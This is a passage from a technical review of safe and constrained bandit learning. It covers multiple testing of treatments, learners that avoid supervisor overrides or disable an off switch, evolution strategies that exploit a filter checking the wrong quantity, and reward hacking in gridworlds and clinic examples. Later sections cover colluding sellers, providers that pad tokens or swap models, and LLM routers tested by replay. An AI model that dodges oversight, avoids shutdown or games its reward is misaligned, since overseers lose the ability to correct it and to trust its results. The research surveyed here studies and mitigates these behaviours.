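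|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 0.7% | 30% |
| 20 | 117 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 400 | 176 | 0.02% | 3% |

If the clinic kept the requirement at 59 uses no matter how many treatments it tested, the chance that at least one risky treatment passes would be 14% with 20 treatments and 95% with 400.

The number of uses required per treatment grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so making the list 20 times as long adds about 58 uses per treatment. Safe treatments also fail the test more often, as the last column shows. For B to pass 90% of the time in a test that tolerates a few injuries, the clinic would need roughly 320 patients for a single treatment and roughly 700 for each of 20, by a normal approximation. Checking the results after every patient requires even wider margins, which Cai and Kandasamy's bounds include.

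They also work out which tests are worth doing. A learner can drop an option on reward alone if its reward is lower than that of the best permitted option, so once B has passed, the clinic never needs to measure C's harm rate. If an unsafe option has a higher reward, the learner can rule it out only by testing its safety. The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the option's harm rate and the limit, so a treatment with a harm rate of 0.08 takes nearly three times as many as A. A reward-maximising learner is most likely to mistakenly pick high-reward treatments just over the limit, which are also among those that take the most tests to exclude.

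The same bias affects budgets. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, simulated the choice of a treatment strategy for sepsis from noisy estimates of survival and cost. One rule picked the strategy with the best estimated survival among those whose estimated average cost was within the budget. The chosen strategy's true average cost exceeded the budget in 4.6% of cases with 7 strategies and 8.0% with 21. A second rule required the estimated chance of overspending to be at most 20%, and its choices never had a true average cost over the budget.

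Part of that success comes from the second rule being stricter even when the estimates are perfect. Depending on the budget, survival under the second rule was 9 to 27 percentage points lower than under the best strategy within the budget, compared with 1 to 4 points lower under the first rule.

Such margins protect against random errors in the estimates, but they can fail when all the estimates are far off in the same direction. When Kim and Jang made every cost estimate 30% too low, the stricter rule overspent in 0.7% of cases. When they made every estimate 50% too low, it overspent in 33%.

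A bandit keeps collecting data on whatever it picks, which gives it an advantage over a single selection. Suppose a risky treatment passed with two injuries in 50 patients. If the clinic keeps updating the estimate, about 17 more patients at the true rate of 0.08 would push the observed rate above 0.05, and the filter would remove the treatment. The learner would then move on to the next risky treatment that had passed. But a safe treatment that failed through bad luck gets no more patients, so its record never improves. If the clinic instead fixes its list of approved treatments after the first 50 patients, it corrects neither kind of mistake.

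### Learning from overrides

The usual model of reinforcement learning assumes that whatever action the learner chooses is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption. Their "modified-action" model adds a function

P(a | π, s)

which gives the chance that action a happens in situation s when the learner's policy is π. The function takes the whole policy as its input. It can therefore represent a filter that looks at one proposal at a time, but also a supervisor who checks how the learner would behave elsewhere before letting it continue.

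A learner can work around its filter in two ways. It can steer towards situations where the filter constrains it less, for example by avoiding supervision, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its policy so that the filter does not override it in the current situation, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. They prove that the training objective determines which of these incentives a learner has.

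| What training optimises | Example | Steers towards less constraint | Shapes policy to avoid overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward received | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Value of each action, if the best action follows | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value of each action, if the learner's own next choice follows | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Value of each action, given what really happens next | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

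Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and move towards those that get the most reward. Anything that changes the reward, including the filter, therefore affects the policy they learn.

Q-learning estimates the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation, even if the filter would block that next action. It therefore learns the policy that would be best without a filter and keeps proposing actions that the filter blocks. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same policy because it updates as if its next choice will go ahead. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, so it accounts for future overrides but ignores any override of its current choice. In some problems, no policy satisfies Empirical Sarsa's objective.

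The convergence proofs for these three methods require the learner to take every action infinitely often in every situation. A filter that always blocks A violates this condition. A's estimated value then stays at its initial value, which determines whether the learner keeps proposing A.

Langlois and Everitt trained each of the four algorithms 100 times on a task in which a supervisor could stop the learner. Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor and were stopped repeatedly. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervised situation. The evolution strategy changed its policy so that the supervisor did not step in, and it earned the most reward.

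The task's reward was deliberately flawed. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, even though they earn less, because the algorithms' blocked proposals show the supervisor that something is wrong with the reward.

Two smaller tests showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. The learners that left their off switch alone also failed to avoid a drink that made most of their later moves random, while those that avoided the drink disabled the switch. Interruption and impairment look alike to a learning algorithm, since in both cases something other than its policy determines what happens. The designer can get the right behaviour in both tests, but only by choosing which changes to treat as overrides and which as ordinary consequences of an action.

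*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends the model to drones and adds the chance that a supervisor who has taken control gives it back. Langlois and Everitt also cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to defeat the trained filter that guarded it.

### What remains in a bandit

In a bandit, the current choice does not affect the next situation, so there is nowhere to steer. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa become the same method, which estimates each treatment's average reward from the patients who received it and proposes the treatment with the highest estimate. (If a clinic's choices affect which patients come back, it is no longer a true bandit and the incentive to steer returns.)

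The incentive to shape the policy can remain. Let p be the learner's proposed probabilities and F(p) the probabilities after filtering. The expected reward is

J(p) = Σ F(p)(a) · μ(a)

where μ(a) is the mean reward of treatment a. If F(p) never includes A, the learner can do no better than propose B, although action aliasing may leave it proposing A.

This changes if the filter tests something other than the limit it is supposed to enforce. Suppose the clinic wants every choice to have a harm rate of at most 0.05, but its software checks only the average harm rate of the policy and gives everyone B if that average is too high. For a policy that proposes A with probability p and B otherwise, the reward is

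J(p) = 0.5 + 0.3p if p ≤ 3/8, and 0.5 if p > 3/8

The reward is highest, about 0.61, at p = 3/8. At that value, three in eight patients receive the forbidden treatment and the filter never intervenes.

A learner that compares the total rewards of whole policies, as evolution strategies do, can find this point by trial and error without representing the filter. A learner that estimates each treatment separately will estimate a higher reward for A, propose it every time, and be overridden every time, so all its patients get B. A clinic that judged safety by counting overrides would wrongly prefer the first learner, which has none.

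Langlois and Everitt ran a bandit test of this kind, again with 100 runs per algorithm. The three options paid 1, 0 and −1, and the software tended to carry out the options the policy made unlikely. The three value-based methods put all their probability on the best option and earned an average of −0.46. The evolution strategy put 65% on the worst option and 2% on the best, and earned 0.55. A policy-gradient learner split its probability between the best two options and earned −0.54, so an algorithm that adjusts its policy to raise reward doesn't necessarily succeed when something else changes its choices.

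A designer may also want the learner to adapt to its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots with the same filter they will have in use, so that they learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. If the filter tests the right thing, a learner can avoid an override only by proposing a permitted action.

### A perfect filter with the wrong reward

If a filter permits only options within the limit, the learner has no filter errors to pick out and nothing to gain by avoiding overrides. Oh and colleagues proved that such a filter need not even reduce the reward a learner can reach. A perfect filter is therefore a good answer to the problems above, but it assumes that the reward measures what the designer cares about.

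Suppose the clinic's rewards of 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C are the chances of recovery within a year. Waiting a year is slow, so the clinic records whether the patient has less pain the next day, which has a chance of 0.5 with B and 0.6 with C. The filter always blocks A. The learner correctly finds that C has the higher recorded reward and gives it to everyone, and more data would only make it more certain of C. The recovery rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while the clinic records an average reward of 0.6, no violations and a harm rate of only 0.01.

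*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two causes of reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designer did not intend. Sometimes the reward itself is flawed, and the usual remedy is to revise it. In other cases the reward is reasonable but the environment has a loophole, which a constraint can close. According to the paper, the boundary between these cases is fuzzy. It is also fuzzy in the clinic, where forbidding C would restore B, but only someone who already knew that C's reward was misleading would think to forbid it.

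In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulates a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The recorded reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that look clean, so covering dirt with a rug counts as much as removing it. The true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always used the rug got almost the same sensor score as an honest one (24.0 versus 23.9), but it delivered no dirt, while the honest policy delivered 3.6 pieces on average.

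Osei then trained one robot on the sensor's reward alone and another with a fixed penalty of 2 for each use of the rug and for ending the episode with undelivered dirt:

| Training | Sensor reward | Dirt delivered, out of 4 | Uses of the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensor reward and penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The penalty works here because it covers every way of fooling the sensor. Each piece of dirt that disappears from view is under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot's hands. Over an episode, therefore,

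gain in sensor reward = dirt delivered + number of penalised events

If a filter capped the penalised events at K, the robot would have to deliver at least the gain in sensor reward minus K. With K = 0, the sensor would be a reliable measure. Osei proves this bound but tests only the penalty.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof, partly because it uses a single layout. The penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei describes no demonstrations for the other robot, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

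The reported totals are also questionable. The penalised robot had one penalised event and never used the rug, so it must have finished with one piece of dirt undelivered, although Osei describes its policy as free of such behaviour. The other robot's sensor reading of 23 means that three pieces had disappeared from view, but the totals account for only two.

A penalty like Osei's requires someone to list the exploits in advance. Several 2026 methods try to detect them instead:

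- *IR³* (2026) splits a language model's learned reward into a clean part and a part that comes from reward hacking. In one version it caps the second part with a shadow price, which rises whenever the measured hacking exceeds a ceiling.
- Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, forecast how training would go with and without each new experience, and use the learner's current estimate of value to decide whether to learn from it. This reduced hacking in four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks.
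- Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives less weight to a reward when the learner's own value estimates disagree or when human raters do. It cut hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in simulations, with simulated raters.

Singha points out that an agent can obey every safety constraint and still hack its reward. But the remedy assumes that rewards are most misleading where there is most disagreement, so it would miss the clinic's problem. Everyone agrees about whether a patient has less pain, and after a few hundred patients the estimates for B and C are precise.

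Stopping early is another option, because a flawed reward is often useful at first. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact example with five possible outputs. The score ranks three of them correctly but puts two rare, poor ones at the top. A random output has a true reward of 0.31. Taking the best-scoring of eight raises it to 0.68, since this mostly avoids the common bad output and seldom turns up the rare ones. Taking the best of 100 lowers it to 0.29, and the best of 1,000 to about 0.10. If the scoring error is instead on the most common output, more selection lowers the true reward from the start. In both cases the score keeps rising, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

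Finding where to stop requires a separate measure of the true aim. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording real task results separately from the training reward. The clinic could follow 100 patients on B and 100 on C for a year, and would expect about 50 recoveries with B and 20 with C. It can do this only if some patients are still getting B. A learner that has settled on C will keep assigning B only under a probability floor.

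## Options that misreport their cost or quality

In the examples so far, the learner might pick out the filter's mistakes or react to its overrides, but treatments A, B and C did nothing to get picked. Companies, contractors and bidders gain when the learner picks them, and they control part of what the learner observes. A supplier can quote a low price and add charges later, or deliver a cheaper product than the one it advertised.

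### What a seller can keep for itself

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) treats every option as a seller. When the learner picks a seller, the seller receives a private value v between 0 and 1, gives the learner an amount x and keeps v − x. The learner sees only x. An investment manager who reports lower returns than the fund earned would fit this model.

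Suppose one seller's value is always 1 and the other's is always 0.8. If they compete, the first gives the learner slightly more than 0.8 each time, wins almost every round and keeps about 0.2. The second gets nothing. But if neither gives the learner anything, the learner has no reason to prefer either, so it picks each about half the time. The first seller then averages about 0.5 per round and the second about 0.4, so both earn more than they would by competing, while the learner gets nothing.

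Braverman and colleagues prove that sellers can sustain such an arrangement against any learner that has low regret even when rewards change arbitrarily. Sellers who know the learner's algorithm and each other's value distributions can do this without communicating or seeing what the other hands over. A seller that has been picked less often than its rival hands over a tiny amount, which draws the learner back. If it falls too far behind, it hands over everything it earns from then on, so its rival gains little by breaking the arrangement. Over a million rounds, the learner gets about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 800,000 if the sellers had competed.

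The learner's regret stays low throughout because regret is the gap between what the learner received and what the best single seller offered in the same rounds, and both sellers offered almost nothing.

The theorem shows that a bad equilibrium exists, but it doesn't show that sellers will find it. With more than two sellers, the proof also requires the best two to be close in value. It is an open question whether a low-regret learner could do well in some other equilibrium.

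The proposed remedy has three steps:

1. Pick each seller once, and treat the amount w that it hands over as a report of its average value.
2. Tell the seller with the highest report what the second-highest was, and keep picking it for almost all the remaining rounds as long as it hands over exactly that amount.
3. At the end, give each seller about u + ln w rounds in which it can keep everything, where u is a constant.

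Step 3 makes honest reports worthwhile. A seller with average value μ pays its reported value w at the start and later gets free rounds worth μ(u + ln w). Its net gain is largest when it reports honestly, at w = μ. In step 2, a seller's report affects whether it wins but not how much it must then pay.

If two sellers have values of 1 and 0.8, the learner gets 0.8 in nearly every round, and no mechanism can guarantee more than the second-best seller's value in the worst case. However, each seller must know its own average value, and the averages must stay fixed because all the learning happens in the first few rounds.

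### Prices under a ceiling

Suppose two companies supply treatment B. Company X can make a dose for 0.30 and company Y for 0.40, and the clinic's filter permits any price up to 0.50. The learner maximises reward among the permitted options. Both companies' doses work equally well, so neither company gains patients by charging less, and both charge 0.50.

Buying B at the higher price satisfies the filter but costs the clinic 0.10 more per dose than before. If the 0.50 were a limit on average cost instead, the higher price would leave no money for A. The share of A in the best mixture would fall from one-sixth to zero, and the reward would fall from 0.55 to 0.50.

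| Rule | What X asks | What the clinic pays |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any price up to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest bid wins and gets its own price | Just under 0.40, if X knows Y's cost | About 0.40 |
| Lowest bid wins and gets the second-lowest bid | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The last two rules cost the same here, but under the first of them X has to guess Y's cost. If X guesses 0.46 and asks for 0.45, Y can win by asking for 0.44, even though Y is the more expensive producer.

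Under the second-lowest rule, X doesn't need to guess. Asking 0.35 instead of 0.30 would still bring it 0.40, and asking 0.45 would lose the contract. Y can't gain by lying either, because if it asked 0.29 it would win but receive only 0.30 for a dose that costs it 0.40.

The rule is vulnerable to collusion. If Y agrees to ask for 0.50, X receives 0.50, and the two companies have an extra 60 to share over 600 patients.

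A ceiling is also weak when part of the cost is determined after the choice. Language-model providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the customer learns the number of tokens only when the answer arrives. Suppose the ceiling is 0.5 cents per answer, and an answer normally takes 1,000 tokens and costs 0.4 cents. The provider can stretch the answer to 1,250 tokens without breaking the ceiling. If the filter checks only the average bill so far, the provider can go further by "banking" its earlier low charges. After 500 answers at 0.4 cents each, it can charge 0.6 cents each for the next 500 before the average reaches the limit.

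### Auctions that also learn quality

Paying the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid is simple when the sellers are equally good. If the buyer still has to learn their quality, a low bid also gets a seller picked more often early on, which changes the buyer's estimates and therefore its later choices and payments.

*Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) proposes two ways to handle sellers who may misreport their costs. In the first, the buyer initially ignores bids when picking sellers and pays each one the maximum possible cost. The buyer then stops updating its quality estimates, picks the seller with the highest estimated value minus bid, and pays the highest bid at which that seller would still have won. Honest bidding is then each seller's best strategy whatever the others do, but regret is of order T^(2/3), the same as for an ordinary learner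 that runs a fixed-length trial.

The second version keeps updating the estimates that determine who wins, but not those that determine the payment. Regret falls to order √T, but a false bid may bring a small gain. Under a condition on how clearly the winners stand out, this gain is at most of order T^(−1/4) per round. Over a million rounds, that is about 0.03 per round, which could add up to about 32,000 in total.

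*Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Patra, Damle and colleagues, 2026) uses randomness instead. With a small probability, its method raises a provider's bid before choosing, and pays a large bonus if the provider still wins. Suppose the bid is 0.3, the highest possible cost is 1 and the probability is 0.1. The provider normally receives 0.3 when it wins, but 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3 when it wins with a raised bid. The incentives depend only on the expected payment, but a single payment of 7.3 would be far above the clinic's ceiling of 0.50.

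As Chen, Feng and Zhao point out, the proof assumes that the quality estimates do not depend on the bids, even though the algorithm uses the bids to decide which providers to keep testing. The method may still be approximately truthful, but the proof does not establish that it is exactly truthful.

### Providers that do not know their own costs

Both auctions assume that a provider knows its cost, which is doubtful for a language model on an unfamiliar task, because answers vary in length. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, September 2026) drops this assumption. Its platform sends each query to one provider and scores the answer. The platform filters providers optimistically, keeping any whose upper confidence bound on quality reaches the user's threshold.

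Some queries go to permitted providers that have served too few so far, at the maximum price. For the rest, the platform picks the lowest value of b − c·β, where b is the bid, c is the maximum cost of a query and β is a margin that shrinks as the provider serves more. The winner i receives

c·βᵢ + min (bⱼ − c·βⱼ), taken over the other permitted providers j

up to a maximum of c. If two providers have served equally often, the margins cancel and the payment is the rival's bid. If the rival has served less, the payment is lower. With c = 1 and margins of 0.05 for X and 0.12 for Y, bids of 0.30 and 0.40 give X a payment of 0.33.

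A provider maximises its worst-case profit by bidding its average cost so far. It doesn't know how many queries are still to come, so the current one may be the last. Its bid doesn't affect the size of the payment, so bidding this estimate of its cost wins exactly the queries whose payment covers the estimate. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the clinic's two companies, and a provider that expects thousands more queries might plan differently. If bids differ from the estimates by limited amounts, the average payment can differ from the competitive price by the same amounts.

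If everyone bids this way, the share of queries going to the cheapest qualified provider approaches 100%, and the average payment approaches the second-lowest average cost among qualified providers. The proven convergence rate is slow, of order T^(−1/3) at best.

Rontogiannis and colleagues tested the platform on 70,000 queries, using recorded answers from Llama and Qwen models. By the end, at least 96% of queries went to the cheapest qualified provider.

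| Test | Simulated providers | Payment compared with winner's cost | Payment compared with list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 4 | 10% higher | 12% lower |
| School mathematics | 9 | 71% higher | 37% higher |

These payments exclude the queries for which the platform paid the maximum price. In the mathematics test, even with truthful bids, users would have been better off paying the winner's list price, because the other qualified providers were much more expensive.

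The experiment provides little evidence about providers' honesty, because every simulated provider followed the recommended strategy. The costs were also estimated by assuming that all list prices include the same 25% markup.

The theorems also assume that each provider's quality stays fixed. Suppose a provider averages 0.9 over 10,000 queries and then switches to a cheaper model that averages 0.6. With a threshold of 0.75, it could serve another 10,000 queries before its overall average fell to the threshold, and the optimistic margin would extend this slightly.

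### Swapped models and padded bills

A provider that charges by the token can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) describe this as moral hazard, the economists' term for a hidden action that benefits one side at the other's expense. They propose contracts that tie payment to an automated measure of quality.

*Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies providers that can both swap models and inflate token counts. Its mechanism resembles the three-step remedy for strategic sellers. The user tests every provider, then gives most of the work to the best one, on condition that it delivers at least what the second-best delivered in the test. At the end, each provider gets some unchecked queries as a reward for having behaved well earlier.

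Under this mechanism, the best provider still profits most by cheating until the user is no better off than with the second-best provider. In a simulation with a million queries, the user's total benefit was about 611,000 when the best provider cheated this way and 808,000 when it was honest. Cao and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this kind can guarantee the user a fixed share of that difference. They assume that providers don't collude and that a more expensive model always serves the user better.

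The proposals differ in what a provider has to know for its best strategy to be the intended one:

| Proposal | What a provider can misreport | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues | The value it received | Its own average value |
| Patra and colleagues | Its cost | Its own cost |
| Chen, Feng and Zhao | Its cost, in one bid for the whole run | Its own cost |
| Cao and colleagues | The model it runs and the token count | How well each of its models performs |
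| Rontogiannis and colleagues | Its cost | Only the costs of queries it has already served |

Charging by the character is a simpler remedy for one kind of false bill. A provider that charges by the token can overstate the count, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways and the customer can't check which split the model used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proves that only a price based on the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport the split. In the paper's example, "Damascus" can count as one token or four, but it always has eight characters. Charging by the character does not help if the provider makes the answer longer.

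### How often providers misreport

A proof that providers can gain by lying is not evidence that any of them do. They may care about their reputation, fear lawsuits or never have thought of it. Measuring how often providers lie requires audits of real services.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that answers are easy to pad. Each of its five methods, such as adding a hidden instruction to every request, made answers more than ten times as long on average. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, so a customer might not notice.

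The audit sends the same question twice, once with an added request that encourages a longer answer. The request makes a normal service's answer much longer, but it has less effect on a service that already pads its answers, because little room is left to lengthen them. In tests on four open models, the audit wrongly flagged normal services less than 2% of the time on average.

The audit flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. If the error rate were the same for these services, we would expect less than one false alarm, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But the audit can't establish a motive, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one that the provider made to improve them. The sample is also so small that, even if the 15 services were a random selection, the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 73%.

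It is harder to detect when a provider swaps in a different model. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), tests that use only the output text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, while tests that use the model's word probabilities fail because those vary slightly between runs even when the model hasn't changed.

Providers can overcharge for a common technique in which a model answers a question several times and returns the most frequent answer, because they charge for every attempt. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider can run unnecessary attempts and reorder them so that each one looks necessary, and that even the best possible audit cannot reliably tell its records from an honest provider's.

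## Tests on recorded data: language-model routers and tax audits

Replay means running an algorithm on records in which the outcomes of its choices are already known. For each recorded case the algorithm makes a choice, the researcher looks up the result, and the algorithm learns from it as if it had just happened.

Testing an algorithm on recorded data is simple only if the records contain a result for every choice the algorithm might make. A clinic's records contain one result per patient. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced a way to use such records. The method is simplest when the old system chose at random. If the algorithm's choice matches the recorded one, the test keeps the record and the algorithm learns from it. Otherwise the test skips the record. If a clinic gave treatments A,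 B and C with equal probability, any new algorithm's choices will match about a third of the records, so 3,000 records give a fair test of about 1,000 rounds. The method is provably unbiased, and its results agreed well with live tests on Yahoo's front page. A simulator has no such guarantee because modelling introduces its own bias, as *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) points out.

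The method fails on the clinic's filtered records, which contain no patient on A. If UCB1 chooses A, no record matches. UCB1 then receives no new data, so it keeps choosing A and the test skips every remaining record.

Because replay skips records, conditions also change faster for the algorithm being tested than they would in live use. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) describes the effect for news, where an article stays active for a few hours to two days and attracts fewer clicks as it ages. With 30 articles to choose from, replay keeps about one visit in 30, so an article that was live for a day gets only 48 minutes' worth of traffic. Adding more records doesn't help, because they cover later days with different articles. The paper suggests this faster change is why a UCB-like method that ignored all information about the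 visitor won a contest judged by replay.

Researchers who study language models can avoid skipping records by running every model on every prompt and saving all the answers. Every method then faces the same prompts at the same prices, and the researcher can calculate exactly what it spent, how quickly it adapted to a change, and how far it fell short of the best possible choices. But the records don't show how users and providers would react to a method's choices. A user who gets a poor answer might rephrase the question or leave, and a provider that loses business might cut its price or pad its bills.

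### A router with a limit on average cost

A router sends each incoming request to one of several language models. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, presents a router that tries to get the best answers while keeping the average cost per request below a limit B. It has no total budget to divide up, because nobody knows how many requests will come. The main tests use three models, whose costs span a roughly 530-fold range:

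| Model | Cost per request | Average quality | Scaled cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000029 | 0.793 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large | $0.00053 | 0.923 | 0.33 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | $0.015 | 0.932 | 0.58 |

The scaled cost is the logarithm of the price per token, stretched so that $0.0001 per thousand tokens becomes 0 and $0.10 becomes 1. For each request, ParetoBandit does the following, where λ is the shadow price:

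1. If λ is above zero, drop every model whose price per token exceeds the highest price on the list divided by 1 + λ.
2. Give each remaining model the score: predicted quality + exploration bonus − (0.3 + λ) · scaled cost.
3. Send the request to the model with the highest score, and observe the quality and cost of the answer.
4. Update the running average of cost to 0.95 · old average + 0.05 · latest cost.
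5. Change λ by 0.05 · (running average / B − 1), keeping it between 0 and 5.

One of the tested limits was $0.0003 per request. If every prompt is average and the exploration bonus is negligible, the scores with λ at zero are 0.793 for Llama, 0.823 for Mistral and 0.757 for Gemini. The router picks Mistral, which costs nearly twice the limit, so λ rises. When λ reaches about 0.09, Mistral and Llama have equal scores, and from then on the router switches between them.

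One Gemini request costs 50 times this limit. If the running average were at the limit, that request would raise it to 3.45 times the limit and increase λ by 0.12, enough to send the next requests to Llama. The average falls slowly, so λ would keep rising for about 25 more requests, to about 1.3.

The filter in step 1 removes Gemini, the most expensive model, as soon as λ is above zero, because it compares each model's price with the highest price divided by 1 + λ. Mistral costs less than a fifth as much per token and would stay until λ passed about 4.6. ParetoBandit then applies a shadow price to the remaining models. Both steps concern only money, and none of its tests includes a safety limit.

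If the clinic used these rules with its average budget of 0.5, it would still give A to about one patient in six, but only to those who happened to arrive while λ was zero. An ordinary shadow price does better when patients differ, because even when it is positive, the patients who would benefit most can still get A.

Taberner-Miller acknowledges that the usual √T regret bounds for total budgets no longer apply. They fail because ParetoBandit limits average cost instead of total cost, uses a running average, imposes the hard ceiling in step 1, and puts costs on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm alone changes the problem considerably, since Gemini costs 28 times as much per request as Mistral but incurs a penalty only 1.75 times as large. Other theory allows for smoothed prices but assumes stable conditions, while ParetoBandit is designed for changing ones. Some properties still hold by construction,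 such as λ staying between 0 and 5 and the router eventually retrying a model it has neglected, but the evidence that the router keeps to its budget comes entirely from tests.

### What the replay showed

Taberner-Miller collected answers from all three models to 11,983 prompts from nine public benchmarks, and a fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, scored the answers. Taberner-Miller used most of the prompts to set the router's starting estimates and settings, and the remaining 1,824 for the tests, with 20 random seeds.

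In the headline result, spending stayed within 0.4% of the limit, but the largest overspend across all the experiments was about 4%. With the limit at $0.00023, the router reached 92% of Gemini's quality at 2% of its cost by sending 56% of requests to Llama and 44% to Mistral. Assigning prompts to the two models at random in the same proportions would reach about 91%, so matching models to prompts added roughly one percentage point.

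In one test, Gemini's price dropped to almost nothing for the middle third of the run and then returned to normal. The table shows spending as a multiple of the limit.

| Limit | Router | Normal price | Gemini nearly free | Normal price again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0003 | Fixed cost penalty | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| $0.0003 | Fixed penalty, forgets old data | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 |
| $0.0003 | ParetoBandit | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
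| $0.0019 | Fixed cost penalty | 3.07 | 0.14 | 3.26 |
| $0.0019 | Fixed penalty, forgets old data | 3.08 | 0.17 | 4.93 |
| $0.0019 | ParetoBandit | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.95 |

A fixed penalty does not respond to what the router spends, so nothing brings spending back down when it exceeds the limit. Forgetting makes this worse. ParetoBandit gradually discounts old results to notice changes (one from 333 requests ago counts 37% as much as a new one). As the data on a model fade, its exploration bonus grows, and the router becomes more likely to choose an expensive model it has rarely used. The adjustable price offsets this. With the limit at $0.0003, ParetoBandit also improved its average quality by 0.071 while Gemini was cheap.

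In another test, Mistral's quality fell by about 18% while its price stayed the same. At a moderate limit of $0.00066, ParetoBandit cut Mistral's share from 71% to 50% and kept to its budget. A baseline without budget control also detected the drop, but overshot its cost target by up to 6.9 times. After Mistral's quality returned to normal, its share recovered more slowly than it had fallen, reaching only 54% by the end of the run, because a router that avoids a model gets little evidence that the model has improved.

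These tests are simpler than real use because the scores arrive immediately and contain no random noise. The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Two other judging models picked the same best answer as DeepSeek-R1 on only about half the prompts, although following DeepSeek-R1's choices still earned at least 97% of the reward available under their scores. A limit on average cost also does not limit total spending. At $0.00066 per request, a million requests cost $660 and ten million cost $6,600.

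### Running out in the middle of a conversation

*SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) studies conversations of up to four questions with one budget for the whole conversation. A strong model costs ten times as much per token as a weak one. If the router spends too much early, the conversation ends before the last question, which may be the hardest. Each choice affects the budget left for later questions, so this is a reinforcement learning problem and not a true bandit.

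Ordinary records do not include budgets, so they contain no examples of running out. Xu and colleagues create such examples by replaying each recorded conversation under five simulated budgets, from 500 to 8,000 units. A conversation whose answers cost 200, 2,000, 200 and 200 fits a budget of 3,000, but with 1,500 it ends at the second answer, and the learner receives a penalty of 5. In this way, 10,000 opening questions produced 2.38 million training examples. The router takes the remaining budget and the conversation as input. Its training method lowers the estimated value of choices that are rare in the data, such as using the strong model when little budget remains.

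Xu and colleagues prove that these examples are valid if the budget does not affect what the models write or what users ask next. This condition would fail if users could see the remaining budget and shortened their questions in response. It holds in the experiment because the follow-up questions came from a language model that simulated the user and had no information about the budget.

With a budget of 5,000, the results were:

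| Policy | Average cost | Ran out of money | Use of strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the weak model | 914 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Always the strong model | 5,146 | 70.9% | 100% |
| Imitating the records | 3,482 | 31.8% | 47.6% |
| SeqRoute, no extra charge for cost | 3,275 | 24.3% | 39.3% |
| SeqRoute, moderate charge | 1,400 | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| SeqRoute, high charge | 921 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Simple budget rule | 3,837 | 0.1% | 57.4% |

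SeqRoute beats imitating the recorded choices, but the records were designed to contain equal numbers of weak-model and strong-model choices, so imitating them is not much better than choosing at random. SeqRoute gets its failure rate below 1% only by almost never using the strong model.

The simple rule uses the strong model whenever the remaining budget per remaining question covers that model's typical cost of 2,000. With 5,000 for four questions, it has 1,250 for each, so it starts with the weak model, which typically costs 188. That leaves about 1,600 for each of the other three questions, so it uses the weak model again. It then has about 2,300 for each of the last two and can use the strong model for both. This rule saves money for later, which is the behaviour SeqRoute is supposed to learn, and it almost never runs out. It costs 4.2 times as much as the most cautious version of SeqRoute,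 but that version is in effect the weak model.

It is unclear whether the extra spending improves the answers. Xu and colleagues add up quality scores along the recorded conversation, so the totals are a poor guide to what the router's own choices would have produced. The totals are also hard to interpret, because the weak model's average is −2.94 even though each answer scores between 0 and 1 and the model almost never runs out of budget.

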